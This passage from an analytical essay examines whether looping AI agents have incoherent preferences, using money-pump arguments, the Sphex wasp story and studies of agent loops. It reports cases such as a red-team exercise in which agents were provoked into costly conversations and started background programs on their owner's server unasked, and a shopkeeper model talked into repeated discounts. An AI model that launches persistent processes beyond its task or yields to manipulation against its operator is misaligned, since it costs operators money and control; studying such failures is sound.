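Ngo's objection somewhat challenges anyone who says that the repeater has no preferences, because they need to explain how they know. But it doesn't easily settle the question in the behaviourist's favour. To establish what the system does "across a range of circumstances", we need much more than the log of one loop. We need to know what the system would do if circumstances changed, and we can often find that out by changing them.

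### Testing for a preference behind a loop

One way to do this is to make the retrier give something up each time it repeats the loop, since an agent should be willing to give up at least a little for something it strictly prefers. Suppose the retrier has a limited number of rounds for its whole task and can see how many are left. An experimenter could deduct two rounds for repeating a search and one for anything else, then raise the deduction for repeated searches. If the retrier keeps searching when the deduction is small and stops when it is large, it is trading searches off against something else, as it would if it had a preference. If it keeps searching however large the deduction is, it might have an extremely strong preference, but a stuck mechanism is the simpler explanation.

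The money the loop already costs doesn't count as a payment here, because it comes from the operator and the model may have no information about it. The test is also hard to apply to the repeater, because it isn't clear what the repeater would mind giving up. This is Shah's point again, and it counts somewhat against the idea that the repeater prefers anything.

Another test is to offer the system a way out, or tell it what is happening. Gustafsson's argument applies only to people who know in advance what they are facing. If a message such as "this search has returned the same coordinates three times" stops the retrier, it was continuing because it didn't know it was repeating itself. If it has the message and an easy way to stop but still continues, either it prefers to continue or it can't stop.

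The experimenter would need a control, because any new text changes a language model's input and so might break a loop whatever its content. A second group of runs should get an irrelevant message of the same length. The warning's effect is informative only if the warning breaks loops more often than the irrelevant message does.

It also matters whether the system disowns the behavior. If someone bites their nails, says they wish they didn't, and puts on gloves to prevent it, we don't usually conclude that they prefer bitten nails. A language model's words are weaker evidence, because they come from the same process as the loop, and a model that has learned from human writing can produce a convincing apology whatever caused the mistake. It would be better evidence if the model corrected the output when it could, or took steps to avoid repeating the mistake.

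A system might behave in these tests as if it had a preference and still not be incoherent. A child who pays for another carousel ride ends up back where they started, but they get the ride they paid for. A retrier that paid to keep searching might likewise enjoy searching. To find a cycle in its preferences, the experimenter would also have to offer the options in pairs, for example searching or marking, marking or stopping, and stopping or searching.

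### A model that kept writing 48

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes a behaviour during training that the company calls "answer thrashing". The model goes back and forth between two answers to a problem. In the card's example, it is trying to find the area S of a triangle. It derives −½S = −12, which makes S equal to 24, but writes 48. It then works out 24 again, writes that it keeps putting 48 by accident, and puts 48 again. This continues, partly in capital letters, and at one point the model writes that a demon has possessed it. It derives 24 once more before giving 48 as its final answer.

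This looks more like the reverser than a token-level loop because the wording keeps changing, though it involves an answer rather than a settings file.

Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where training had rewarded the wrong answer. In one problem, the correct area was 24, but the model had received more reward for 48. The researchers traced the answer to a "say 48" feature, a pattern of internal activity that pushes the model towards that answer. The feature was already active in the problem statement, before the model had done any working. Another tool, which turns internal activity into text, produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorised the wrong answer.

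Nobody designed the episode to test preferences, but it bears on two of the tests above. The model didn't need to be told what was happening, because it repeatedly wrote both the right answer and that it kept giving the wrong one. Giving 24 at any point would also have ended the loop. So ignorance doesn't explain this loop, though it might explain the retrier's. The remaining explanations are that the model preferred 48 or that it couldn't avoid writing it.

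Most of what the model wrote suggests an inability. It apologises for 48, corrects it and calls it an accident. But it doesn't disown the answer consistently. In a few places it proposes to accept 48 and move on, or announces that it will give 48 because its fingers are possessed. When Anthropic asked about answer thrashing in interviews before release, one copy of the model said that in such cases its computation was "being overridden by something external to its reasoning". This is a clear disavowal, but it is weak evidence because the copy was commenting on the phenomenon in an interview, and Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's perspective.

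The researchers also found that internal features related to panic and frustration were active in some of these episodes. This does not prove that the model wanted to stop. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress.

The model had nothing to give up in exchange for either answer. The closest equivalent was the training reward, which was higher for 48. Someone could argue that the model had learned to prefer the rewarded answer, and that this conflicted with a preference for the true one, like the couple who can't agree on the mountain or the sea. The "say 48" feature fits a memorised response better, because it was tied to recognising this problem and not to weighing the two answers. But if a preference is whatever plays the right role in producing choices, a memorised response that influenced enough choices could count as one.

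A further experiment could help to decide whether the model has a bad habit or a preference. Researchers could show it two finished solutions to the triangle problem, one ending in 24 and the other in 48, and ask which to submit. If it chose 24 there, and wrote 48 only when it had to produce the answer itself, it would have a bad habit. It would have something much more like a preference if it chose 48 in every format and gave up something else to do so. Even that would not be a preference cycle, since always choosing 48 over 24 is consistent.

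## The view that the verdict depends on how states are described

Choices can form a cycle only if two different moments count as the same state. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo takes Yudkowsky's example of a traveller who circles between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and has them pay $50 for each leg. This apparent preference cycle costs the traveller $150, but they return slightly older and with memories of the trip. If San Francisco with those memories is a different outcome from San Francisco without them, the traveller hasn't returned to an earlier state, and the three choices don't contradict one another.

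On this view, the question of whether a loop is incoherent has no answer until someone says which differences between states matter.

### Snapshots and histories

Ngo considers two kinds of outcome that an agent might care about: snapshots of the world at an instant, and entire histories of the world. If outcomes are histories, no set of choices can be incoherent, because we can always suppose that the agent most values the histories in which it makes exactly those choices. For example, we can suppose that the traveller likes round trips. If outcomes are snapshots, the round trip is incoherent only if two snapshots match, and no two snapshots ever match exactly.

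In everyday life we ignore most of the differences. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, although the second offer leads to having an ice cream *and* remembering the refusal. Ngo's point is that no theorem obliges an agent to ignore what we ignore. (Ngo later added a note expressing doubt about these two definitions, but stands by the broad argument.)

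People have preferences about histories, though it would be convenient to rule them out. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot of the world shows whether the author succeeded, since records from earlier years may be lost or forged. Ngo credits Rohin Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. The musician would not be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

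### Why every language model passes

A language model comes with a very fine-grained description of its states, which is the whole text so far. The text only gets longer, so no text occurs twice in one run, and each text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The commenter dx26 pointed out that under such a description, every policy, including every language model, passes the coherence test in johnswentworth's essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents*.

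As in the toy coherence theorem, a policy passes the test if some set of values for the final states would make it optimal. In the strict version, the policy must always move to the state from which it can reach the best final state, and must pick at random if there is a tie, so a policy that never picks at random can't pass by valuing all final states equally. The essay's example of failure is a system that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, although it could keep what it has. No set of values makes this optimal, because each item in the cycle would have to be worth more than the one before it.

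For language models, dx26 suggested giving high values to the texts along the policy's own path and values near zero to the rest, but did not work through the details. It is easy to write down an assignment that covers every text. Suppose that the software always picks the model's likeliest token, and that every text ends T tokens after the prompt. For any text s, let d(s) be the number of tokens after the prompt that differ from what the policy would have added at that point. We can work out d(s) from the text alone, because the text records every step that led to it. Now value each finished text at

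U(s) = −d(s).

Suppose the text so far contains k departures from the policy. If the model follows the policy from here on, the finished text will be worth −k. If it adds a different token even once, the finished text will be worth at most −(k + 1). So the policy's token is strictly the best after every text, including texts that the policy would never have produced, and the policy passes the strict version of the test.

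If the software picks at random from a few likely tokens, we can count only the other tokens as departures, and the proof still works. The proof fails if the software has some chance of picking any token, because then no token counts as a departure, and the policy passes only if it values all finished texts equally.

The repeater therefore passes when the software always picks the most likely token. Its forty-first copy of a sentence follows a text that contains forty copies, and that text had never occurred before. A model that prints only commas also passes. The toy coherence theorem can't show that either model is incoherent, because it applies only when two states lead to the same pair of next states, and no two different texts lead to the same next text.

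Replacing pass and fail with a score doesn't distinguish the repeater from even the most careful writer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures how likely a policy is to be optimal for randomly chosen rewards, and divides this by the chance of drawing the same policy at random from all policies. The paper shows that the two chances differ in certain environments where a state can lead straight back to itself. But if all texts have the same length and each step's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, relabelling the tokens that can follow each text can turn any policy into any other without changing the odds of any set of rewards. All policies are then equally likely to be optimal, so each scores exactly 1.

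### Bringing the cycle back

Suppose we treat two texts as the same state whenever their last fifty tokens match. If the repeater's sentence is twelve tokens long, then once the run is long enough, the last fifty tokens recur every twelve steps, and the repeater cycles through twelve states. It could end the text at any of them, but whichever state it is in one step before the length limit, it always continues to the next. For these choices to be consistent, each state would have to be a better ending than the one before it, all the way round the cycle, which is impossible. The repeater therefore fails the strict test for the same reason as the system with the cookie.

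The reverser also passes under the finest description, because its log of actions and results only grows. If we group the logs by what the settings file contains, there are two states, and the reverser chooses each over the other.

Under the fine description, the cycler doesn't count as incoherent either. "A, when the question was A or B" and "A, when the question was C or A" are different texts, so its three answers never concern the same outcome. To find a preference cycle, we have to count picking A as the same outcome in both prompts. So anyone who says the repeater isn't incoherent because no text ever recurs has to say the same about the cycler, which is the standard case of incoherence.

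| System | Finest description | Coarser description | Result under the coarser description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repeater | The whole text: passes | The last fifty tokens | Goes round a ring and fails |
| The reverser | The whole log: passes | The contents of the settings file | Chooses each setting over the other and fails |
| The retrier | The whole log: passes | The marks on the grid | Stays in one state, which settles nothing |
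| The cycler | The whole prompt and answer: passes | The option it picks | Has a preference cycle and fails |

A description can also be too coarse. If the state is only the last token, an essay that often uses "the" keeps returning to the same state and following it with different words, so ordinary prose looks erratic. Using the last fifty tokens is more reasonable than using one, but nothing about the repeater makes fifty the right number.

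### Which differences count

A money-pump argument needs a description of states that is neither too fine nor too coarse. If the state includes the exact amount of money, the candidate who leaves the dean's office with contract A minus $60 hasn't returned to the starting point, and never will as the losses continue. But if only the contract mattered, the candidate could go round the three contracts ten thousand times without harm. The argument needs the contracts to recur while the money runs down, and the preferences among contracts to stay the same throughout.

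*Money-Pump Arguments* considers a candidate who tries to escape by describing outcomes more finely. The candidate prefers A minus $20 to B, but prefers B to "A minus $20 when I could have kept A". This candidate can turn down the dean's first offer without giving up the original cycle. Gustafsson replies that if we allow any description, any series of choices is rational, because a finer description will always remove the conflict. He therefore adopts the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which says that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference between A minus $20 and "A minus $20 when I could have kept A".

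The principle sometimes favours the finer description. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. Gustafsson treats it as two outcomes, because staying at home makes the person a coward when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, and he thinks it is rational to care about cowardice. He thinks it is not rational to care about the bare fact that a different alternative was available.

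Ngo's traveller can probably use the same defence, since it is hardly irrational to value having made a trip. In the repeater's case, a reader may reasonably prefer one copy of a sentence to forty-one, so by Gustafsson's principle texts with different numbers of copies are different outcomes. The repeater therefore never returns to an earlier state. It keeps moving to states the reader judges worse, which is wasteful but not cyclic.

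The reverser is easier to call incoherent. If nobody has reason to care whether a setting stayed at 30 or went to 60 and back, the settings file is in the same state both times. But the state must include more than the file. Ngo notes in a footnote that it should include an agent's memories, because otherwise it would be incoherent to go somewhere bad and come back to learn something. An agent that runs the tests and reads two files leaves every file unchanged but is still better able to fix the bug.

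Suppose, then, that a state consists of the file's contents and what the agent has learned. At the start, the limit is 30 and the agent knows that one test fails. After raising the limit to 60, it learns that another test fails. When it goes back to 30, it is in a new state, because it now knows that neither setting works. This first round trip can be a reasonable experiment, but raising the limit again completes a cycle, because the agent is back at 60 with both facts known, a state it has already been in. It is hard to say what the agent has "learned", though, because both results are in its log whether or not the model uses them.

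### Shirts and tickets

Participants in an online discussion of preference cycles disagreed about whether preferences concern states. One held that, strictly speaking, preferences are between whole histories of the world, and anything coarser is a convenient approximation. On this view, an agent that pays to go from A to B to C and back for ever may like that history. Another replied that arguments such as the money pump would then make no sense, because they rely on preferences that last through several decisions. Also, nobody ever chooses between complete histories, and if rationality places almost no limits on preferences between them, the theory has little content.

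The defender of histories answered with an example about shirts. Someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. Their money runs down, but they get what they want each day. Suppose instead that, for next Monday alone, they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They start with a ticket for a red shirt on Monday, trade it for a yellow ticket, trade that for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red ticket back. They will wear the same shirt they would have worn without trading, but have a dollar less. If they care only about money and about which shirt they wear on which day, this is a real money pump, even though their preferences concern histories.

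The difference is that the tickets are all for the same day. This suggests a way to test the reverser without first deciding how to group its states. At several points in the run, an experimenter could ask the agent which setting should be in the file *when the job ends*, and make that answer binding unless the agent pays to change it. If the agent pays to change from 30 to 60 and then pays to change back, having learned nothing in between, its choices conflict in the way the money pump requires. If it gives the same answer each time, its edits back and forth are not evidence of a preference cycle.

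A commenter in a separate discussion of Gustafsson's argument offers a more practical way to decide when to look for preferences. According to the commenter, money-pump arguments assume that we want to describe the parts of a system that are about achieving things in the world. For other parts, we can use another description. This fits the four cases fairly well. The reverser is editing a file so that some tests will pass, and it is supposed to get the file's contents right. The repeater may have been answering a question when it began, but it is hard to say what the fortieth copy is meant to achieve. Another participant objected that "achieving things" is too loose, because it also covers people who care about histories. Ngo's musician, for example, is certainly trying to achieve something, but a description of only the last note leaves it out.

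### The wasp at the burrow

Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* were a favourite example of a mindless loop among philosophers and cognitive scientists long before language models existed. In a version that Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, a female wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. Even if the experimenter does this forty times, she never pulls the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

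Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre counted forty repetitions with one wasp, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three tries. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with an American species around 1900, and their wasp broke out of the loop after four to seven displacements. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test of 31 wasps, in which she moved each wasp's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

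The anecdote treats "wasp outside, cricket on the threshold" as one state. If a wasp's behaviour depended only on that, she would do the same thing every time, apart from chance. A wasp that reliably changes her behaviour after a few displacements must be keeping some trace of them, so her first and fifth visits start from different states. An observer sees a loop in the first four visits because the description leaves out this trace. The twelve wasps that never broke out of the loop are more like the wasp in the story, though fifteen trials can't show what a wasp would do on the sixteenth.

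The visits may also have a purpose. Keijzer describes field studies in which some wasps went inside to turn round, which put them in position to grab the prey. Parasites are common around the burrows, so a burrow that was safe a minute ago may no longer be safe. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck. An observer who records only the cricket's position will miss these reasons.

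Keijzer suggests that the wasp story is so popular partly because people automatically sort what they see into agents and non-agents. Once the experimenter can make the wasp repeat herself at will, the wasp no longer seems like an agent.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this sorting into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two explanations of its path. As a device, the triangle follows a rule that fixes its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. As an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. Each explanation gives some probability to the moves that the triangle made. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

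P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the moves on the agent explanation and M_d is their probability on the device explanation.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation made its moves more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was favored by a factor of over 900. The agent explanation was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so an inefficient path does not always favor the device explanation.

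The result for circles depends partly on which goals the observer considers. Here, the only goals considered were the four balloons. If the observer had also considered "keep going in circles", the agent explanation would have fit the behavior much better. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the probability as subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

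Still, their approach gives a reason to discount the goal that lets every language model pass the coherence test. In one version of the calculation, longer explanations start with less weight. The goal "depart from this policy as seldom as possible" is at least as long as the policy, because stating the goal requires writing out the policy. Explaining the repeater as an agent with that goal therefore has no advantage over explaining it as a device that follows the policy. By contrast, a goal such as "win at Go" takes only a few words to state and predicts the moves of a network with a huge number of arbitrary-looking weights.

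The calculation also applies to systems that seem to change their minds. On one path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device explanation did better than one with an agent that had a single fixed goal, but worse than one with an agent that could switch goals. Each switch makes the agent explanation less probable, so it does well only if switches are rare. The reverser might be an agent that wants to fix one test and then, when another fails, wants to fix that one instead. This explains one reversal well, but explaining twenty requires twenty changes of goal, whereas the device explanation requires only a rule that changes 30 to 60 and 60 to 30.

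## Whether anyone can profit from a loop without a preference cycle

In the dean's office, the candidate loses $60 and the dean gains it. When an agent reruns a failed search, somebody also pays, but it is less clear that anyone gains. If money-pump arguments are partly a warning about exploitation, it matters who ends up with the money and whether they can get more.

### Where the money goes

A loss resembles a money pump only if the person who gains from it can keep it going. Sometimes nobody gains, as when a person waits twenty minutes for an answer while a model repeats one sentence. In other cases somebody gains without having caused the loss, as a plumber gains from a burst pipe. The dean can keep the loss going, because the dean both collects the money and decides whether to make another offer.

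Take a hypothetical repeater with a limit of 100,000 tokens, running on a model whose seller charges $10 per million tokens. A run that loops until it reaches the limit costs the operator

100,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1.

The dollar goes to the seller, but the seller didn't start the loop and would have charged the same for 100,000 useful tokens. If it costs the seller 60 cents to run the model for that long, only 40 cents of the dollar is profit. If the seller's computers were already at capacity, the loop may also have displaced another customer's work. The seller would be more like the dean if it had also built the model, knew about the fault, and left it alone for the revenue. Even then, the operator could set a lower limit or buy tokens elsewhere.

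A hypothetical trading program starts with $100. Because someone entered its two prices in the wrong order, it buys a share at $10, sells it at $9, and starts again. Whoever is on the other side of both trades gains $1 a round, even though the program doesn't prefer shares to cash or cash to shares.

The counterparty profits only because the loop includes a transfer. If the error made the program place and cancel orders instead, the loop could run just as long and nobody would gain. The loop also has to repeat, because a single bad trade brings in only $1, and the program needs enough money to keep trading. Buying a share takes $10, so the program can complete 91 rounds, after which it has $9 left and the counterparty has gained $91.

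The owner may step in sooner. If there is a 5% chance after each round that the owner notices and stops the program, the counterparty can expect about 20 rounds, or $20. That wouldn't repay someone who had to spend $50 to find the program. But if the account refills automatically, the counterparty could gain far more than $91.

None of these conditions involves preferences. The dean's candidate meets them too, by paying at every swap, returning to contract A, and having enough cash for another round. A preference cycle can produce a profitable loop, and so can two prices in the wrong order.

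Even if preferences are just patterns in choices, the program's trades alone don't show a preference cycle. The program gives up $10 for a share, which suggests that it prefers the share to $10, and it gives up the share for $9, which suggests that it prefers $9 to the share. To complete the cycle, it would also have to prefer $10 to $9, but it never chooses between them. The owner prefers $10 to $9, so the cycle appears only if we combine the owner's preference with the program's trades.

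People sometimes behave like this program. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping*, an online discussion, one participant describes an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, realise he couldn't pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than he had paid. A few months later he would do it again. His friends liked getting cheap things from him, but as far as the participant knew, none of them had encouraged him to buy anything. Other participants thought he was bad at budgeting or hardly thought about the future, and neither requires a preference cycle. The friends were in the same position as the plumber, though any of them could have acted like the dean by talking him into buying the next console.

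### What the victim has to know

Whether the trading program is a money pump in the strict sense depends on what the victim knows. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter use no information the agent lacks. An agent who loses to someone who knows more need not be irrational. Someone who sells an old painting for $50 to a dealer who recognises the artist has made a bad sale, but there may be nothing wrong with their preferences.

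This condition rules out even the simplest version of the dean's scheme, because a candidate who foresees all three offers will stop after the first swap. Gustafsson shows why with a version in which only the last swap costs money. At the last offer the candidate would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A minus the payment. They prefer C to that, so they keep C and leave without paying. Their preferences still form a cycle, but the dean can't exploit it with this series of offers.

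Gustafsson therefore relies on pumps such as the upfront one, which also work on a candidate who knows everything the dean knows. Ignorance can't explain that candidate's loss, so the candidate's preferences are a much better explanation.

The trading program doesn't meet the condition. Its programmers could store a complete list of future trades in its memory, but the program still wouldn't know what trades were coming, because nothing in it uses the list. It would go on buying at $10 and selling at $9. Gustafsson's arguments also concern agents who are otherwise rational, and a program that can't take account of its own losses isn't. The program is a money pump in the everyday sense that someone can repeatedly take money from it, but a money-pump argument can't use it to show that any preferences are irrational.

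A behaviourist can reply that the owner is $91 poorer whether or not a preference cycle caused the loss. Someone deciding whether to give a system access to a bank account needs to know whether others can drain the account, and may not care whether preferences are part of the explanation. The money-pump index takes a similar approach.

This is a good reason to worry about faulty trading programs but a weaker reason to call them incoherent. The person who sold the painting is also poorer, and so is anyone who buys a used car with a hidden defect. If losing money this way were enough for incoherence, people with perfectly consistent preferences would be incoherent whenever they lost money to someone better informed. The cause also affects the remedy. An appraisal would have prevented the painting seller's loss, and correcting two numbers would stop the trading program's losses. More information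 would not help the candidate facing Gustafsson's upfront offer, who already has all of it.

### Agents with no limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) looked for loops that could run up costs in this way. The researchers collected 6,549 publicly available software projects that use agents, and built a tool that reads a project's code without running it. The tool traces the paths by which an agent's output can lead to another call to the model, then checks whether anything is sure to end the repetition, such as a cap on the number of rounds. It doesn't count a suitable answer from the model as a limit, because the model might never give one.

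The tool flagged 74 possible failures, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one case, a program asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the answer or rejects the plan, with no cap on attempts. Of the 68 failures, 65 could run up unlimited fees for using a model, and in 19 the agent's record of its own work could grow until it no longer fitted in the context window.

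These are potential losses, because Hou and colleagues read the programs and did not see anyone's bills. A program with no cap may still get a readable plan on its first attempt every time. The 47 projects are only about 0.7% of those in the study, but the true share of agents that loop could be much higher. The study left out agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't show, as when the retrier repeats its search. It also left out loops with a cap, which can still waste money until they reach it.

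Hou and colleagues also consider an outsider who can send an agent requests or documents but can't change its code. The outsider might be able to set off a costly loop, but the fees would go to the company that sells the model, which didn't cause the loop. This is closer to vandalism than to a money pump. A business rival might still benefit if the victim had to spend money on the loop instead of on competing.

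Researchers have caused a loss of this kind on purpose. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own email accounts, chat accounts and virtual computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In one test, someone who didn't own the agents started a conversation between two of them that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents' owner bore the cost, which would be about 60 cents at the repeater's hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. The person who started the conversation made no money from it.

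The 60,000 tokens may not all have been wasted. Besides repeating themselves, the two agents designed a procedure for coordinating their work, which nobody had asked for but the owner might conceivably have found useful. Other requests in the same series of tests had longer-lasting effects, because the agents started background programs on the owner's server with no instruction to stop. One request caused no trouble. The agent checked some files for about three minutes, found that nothing was changing, and finished.

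The test grew out of a false alarm. Two agents had been replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down. The exchange looked self-sustaining, but it later turned out to depend on a user who prompted the agents to write more every few messages and could have stopped it at any time. Like the dean, the user could keep the loss going, but the user didn't get any of the money.

### A shop that sold below cost

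The customers of an experimental shop were more like the dean, because they kept what they gained. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat message. Almost all the customers worked for Anthropic, and many enjoyed testing the model's limits.

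Some of the shop's losses benefited nobody. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop missed a profit of about $85, and the customer didn't get the drink.

Customers gained directly from other losses. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, an expensive, dense metal, others began ordering metal cubes too. The model quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. Futurism's *Bot Business Owner*, citing a report in *The New Yorker*, puts the loss from one day's tungsten sale at 17% of the shop's net worth. Customers also talked the model into giving them discount codes and free items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. They could come back and ask again, so they met the condition that separates the dean from the plumber.

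Nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that a preference cycle caused these losses. The model sold the cubes too cheaply because it hadn't checked what they cost, so it is in the same position as the person with the painting.

The discounts are harder to explain by ignorance. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The model called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

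This comes closer to meeting Gustafsson's condition, since somebody had explained the problem to the model. But the shop's full history was too long to fit in the context window, so the model relied on notes, and Anthropic lists memory among the model's main difficulties. The conversation about discounts may not have been in its context when it started offering them again. Anthropic guesses that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. A shopkeeper who cared more about pleasing customers than about profit would also give away discounts, and could have consistent preferences. Nobody ran the kinds of test that might have shown a preference behind the model's behaviour.

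Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, describes a more successful shop. The shopkeeper ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and could now always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks in which the shop lost money on its sales became rare. Anthropic made these changes over the same period, so the results don't show how much each one helped. But cost records and an instruction to do research would do little for a shopkeeper with circular preferences, so the improvement suggests that most of the earlier losses had simpler causes.

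Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and free items fell by half. However, the new agent approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up all of its revenue on those sales. Cutting discounts and free items had partly shifted the losses to refunds and credits. Some employees looked for other ways to gain at the shop's expense, and tried to buy gold bars from it for less than the market price.

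The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", which used up tokens but gave customers nothing. So the shop could run loops that its customers had no way to profit from, while losing money to them through ordinary sales that didn't involve a loop.

### Trading against people

Experimenters have run money pumps on people whose answers were inconsistent. Most of these experiments use pairs of bets like this one from Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003). The safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The riskier bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Many people choose the safer bet when offered both, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to value them separately. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

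An experimenter can profit from a reversal. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at $3 and the riskier bet at $5. The experimenter sells them the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and buys the safer bet back for $3. They end up with no bet and $2 less than they started with.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, made such trades with real money. For each of six pairs of bets, participants chose between the two bets and priced both, and then they repeated the whole task. In one group, the experimenters made one round of trades for every reversal. They had told participants beforehand that they might carry out any trades that fitted the participants' answers, but hadn't described the scheme. The table gives the results as Braga reports them, where the size of a reversal is the gap between the prices of the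 two bets.

| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average size, first run | Average size, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters traded on reversals | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| No such trades | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by about a third in the group that lost money to the trades, and by about a ninth in the other group. So practice may have helped a little, but losing money seems to have helped more. The group that lost money still averaged 1.60 reversals in the second run, and the experimenters could profit from those too.

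In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) kept trading with each participant on the same pair of bets until the participant's answers were consistent. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds of trades to stop reversing. So some of them lost money again after going through the whole series of trades once, which comes fairly close to Gustafsson's condition that the victim know the set-up. Only 5 of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. Braga points out that participants had no chance of playing the bets, so their only reason to choose one answer over another was to avoid the trades. They may have learned to give consistent answers without learning anything about which bet they preferred.

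Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found that experimenters could usually pump money out of these people because they mispriced the bets, not because their preferences were cyclic. The researchers also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 of the reversals, this sum lay between the prices that the person had put on the two bets, which let the researchers identify the source of the inconsistency. Only 10% of these cases involved cyclic choices. In about 65%, people had overpriced the riskier bet compared with their own choices, for example by valuing it at $5 and then taking $4 instead of it. The remaining cases involved underpricing the safer bet, with or without overpricing the riskier one.

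Tversky and colleagues conclude that the main cause is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price than when they choose. Their choices can therefore be consistent with one another and still conflict with their prices, and a trader who can use both will profit from the conflict. The evidence is indirect, because Tversky and colleagues did not study the people whom Berg and colleagues or Chu and Chu traded against, and most of their subjects answered questions about imaginary payoffs. A strict behaviourist could also count prices and choices as one set of preferences, and would then find a cycle. But if only the choices count, most of the people in such experiments probably lost money without having a preference cycle.

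This kind of trading is hard to find outside the laboratory. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, observe that open money pumping usually occurs only in confidence tricks. They think people protect themselves mainly through simple rules, such as ignoring offers from strangers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. In their experiment, preference reversals persisted through repeated markets in which nobody traded against participants' individual inconsistencies. People seem to learn something from being exploited that they may not learn from buying and selling alone.

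Participants in the online discussion about real-world money pumps suggest further reasons why such pumps are rare. The gain on each trade may be too small to justify the effort of finding a victim, and the victim of a successful pump eventually runs out of money or learns from the losses. One participant adds that someone with changeable preferences might still be vulnerable to a series of short pumps, since fixing one inconsistency may leave another.

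Software responds to losses differently from the people in these experiments. Most of Chu and Chu's participants changed their answers after one or two rounds and remembered the lesson when they saw new bets. A language model that starts each conversation afresh will not remember an earlier loss unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of the loss. The shopkeeper could keep notes, but it still went back to offering discounts. The faulty trading program can't learn at all, so its counterparty can keep collecting $1 a round until the money runs out or the owner intervenes.

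## Why language models repeat text, and what scale has changed

The faulty trading program loops because someone entered two prices in the wrong order. The repeater can print one sentence forty times without any such mistake, because of how language models learn to predict text and how the surrounding software picks each token.

### How one copy leads to the next

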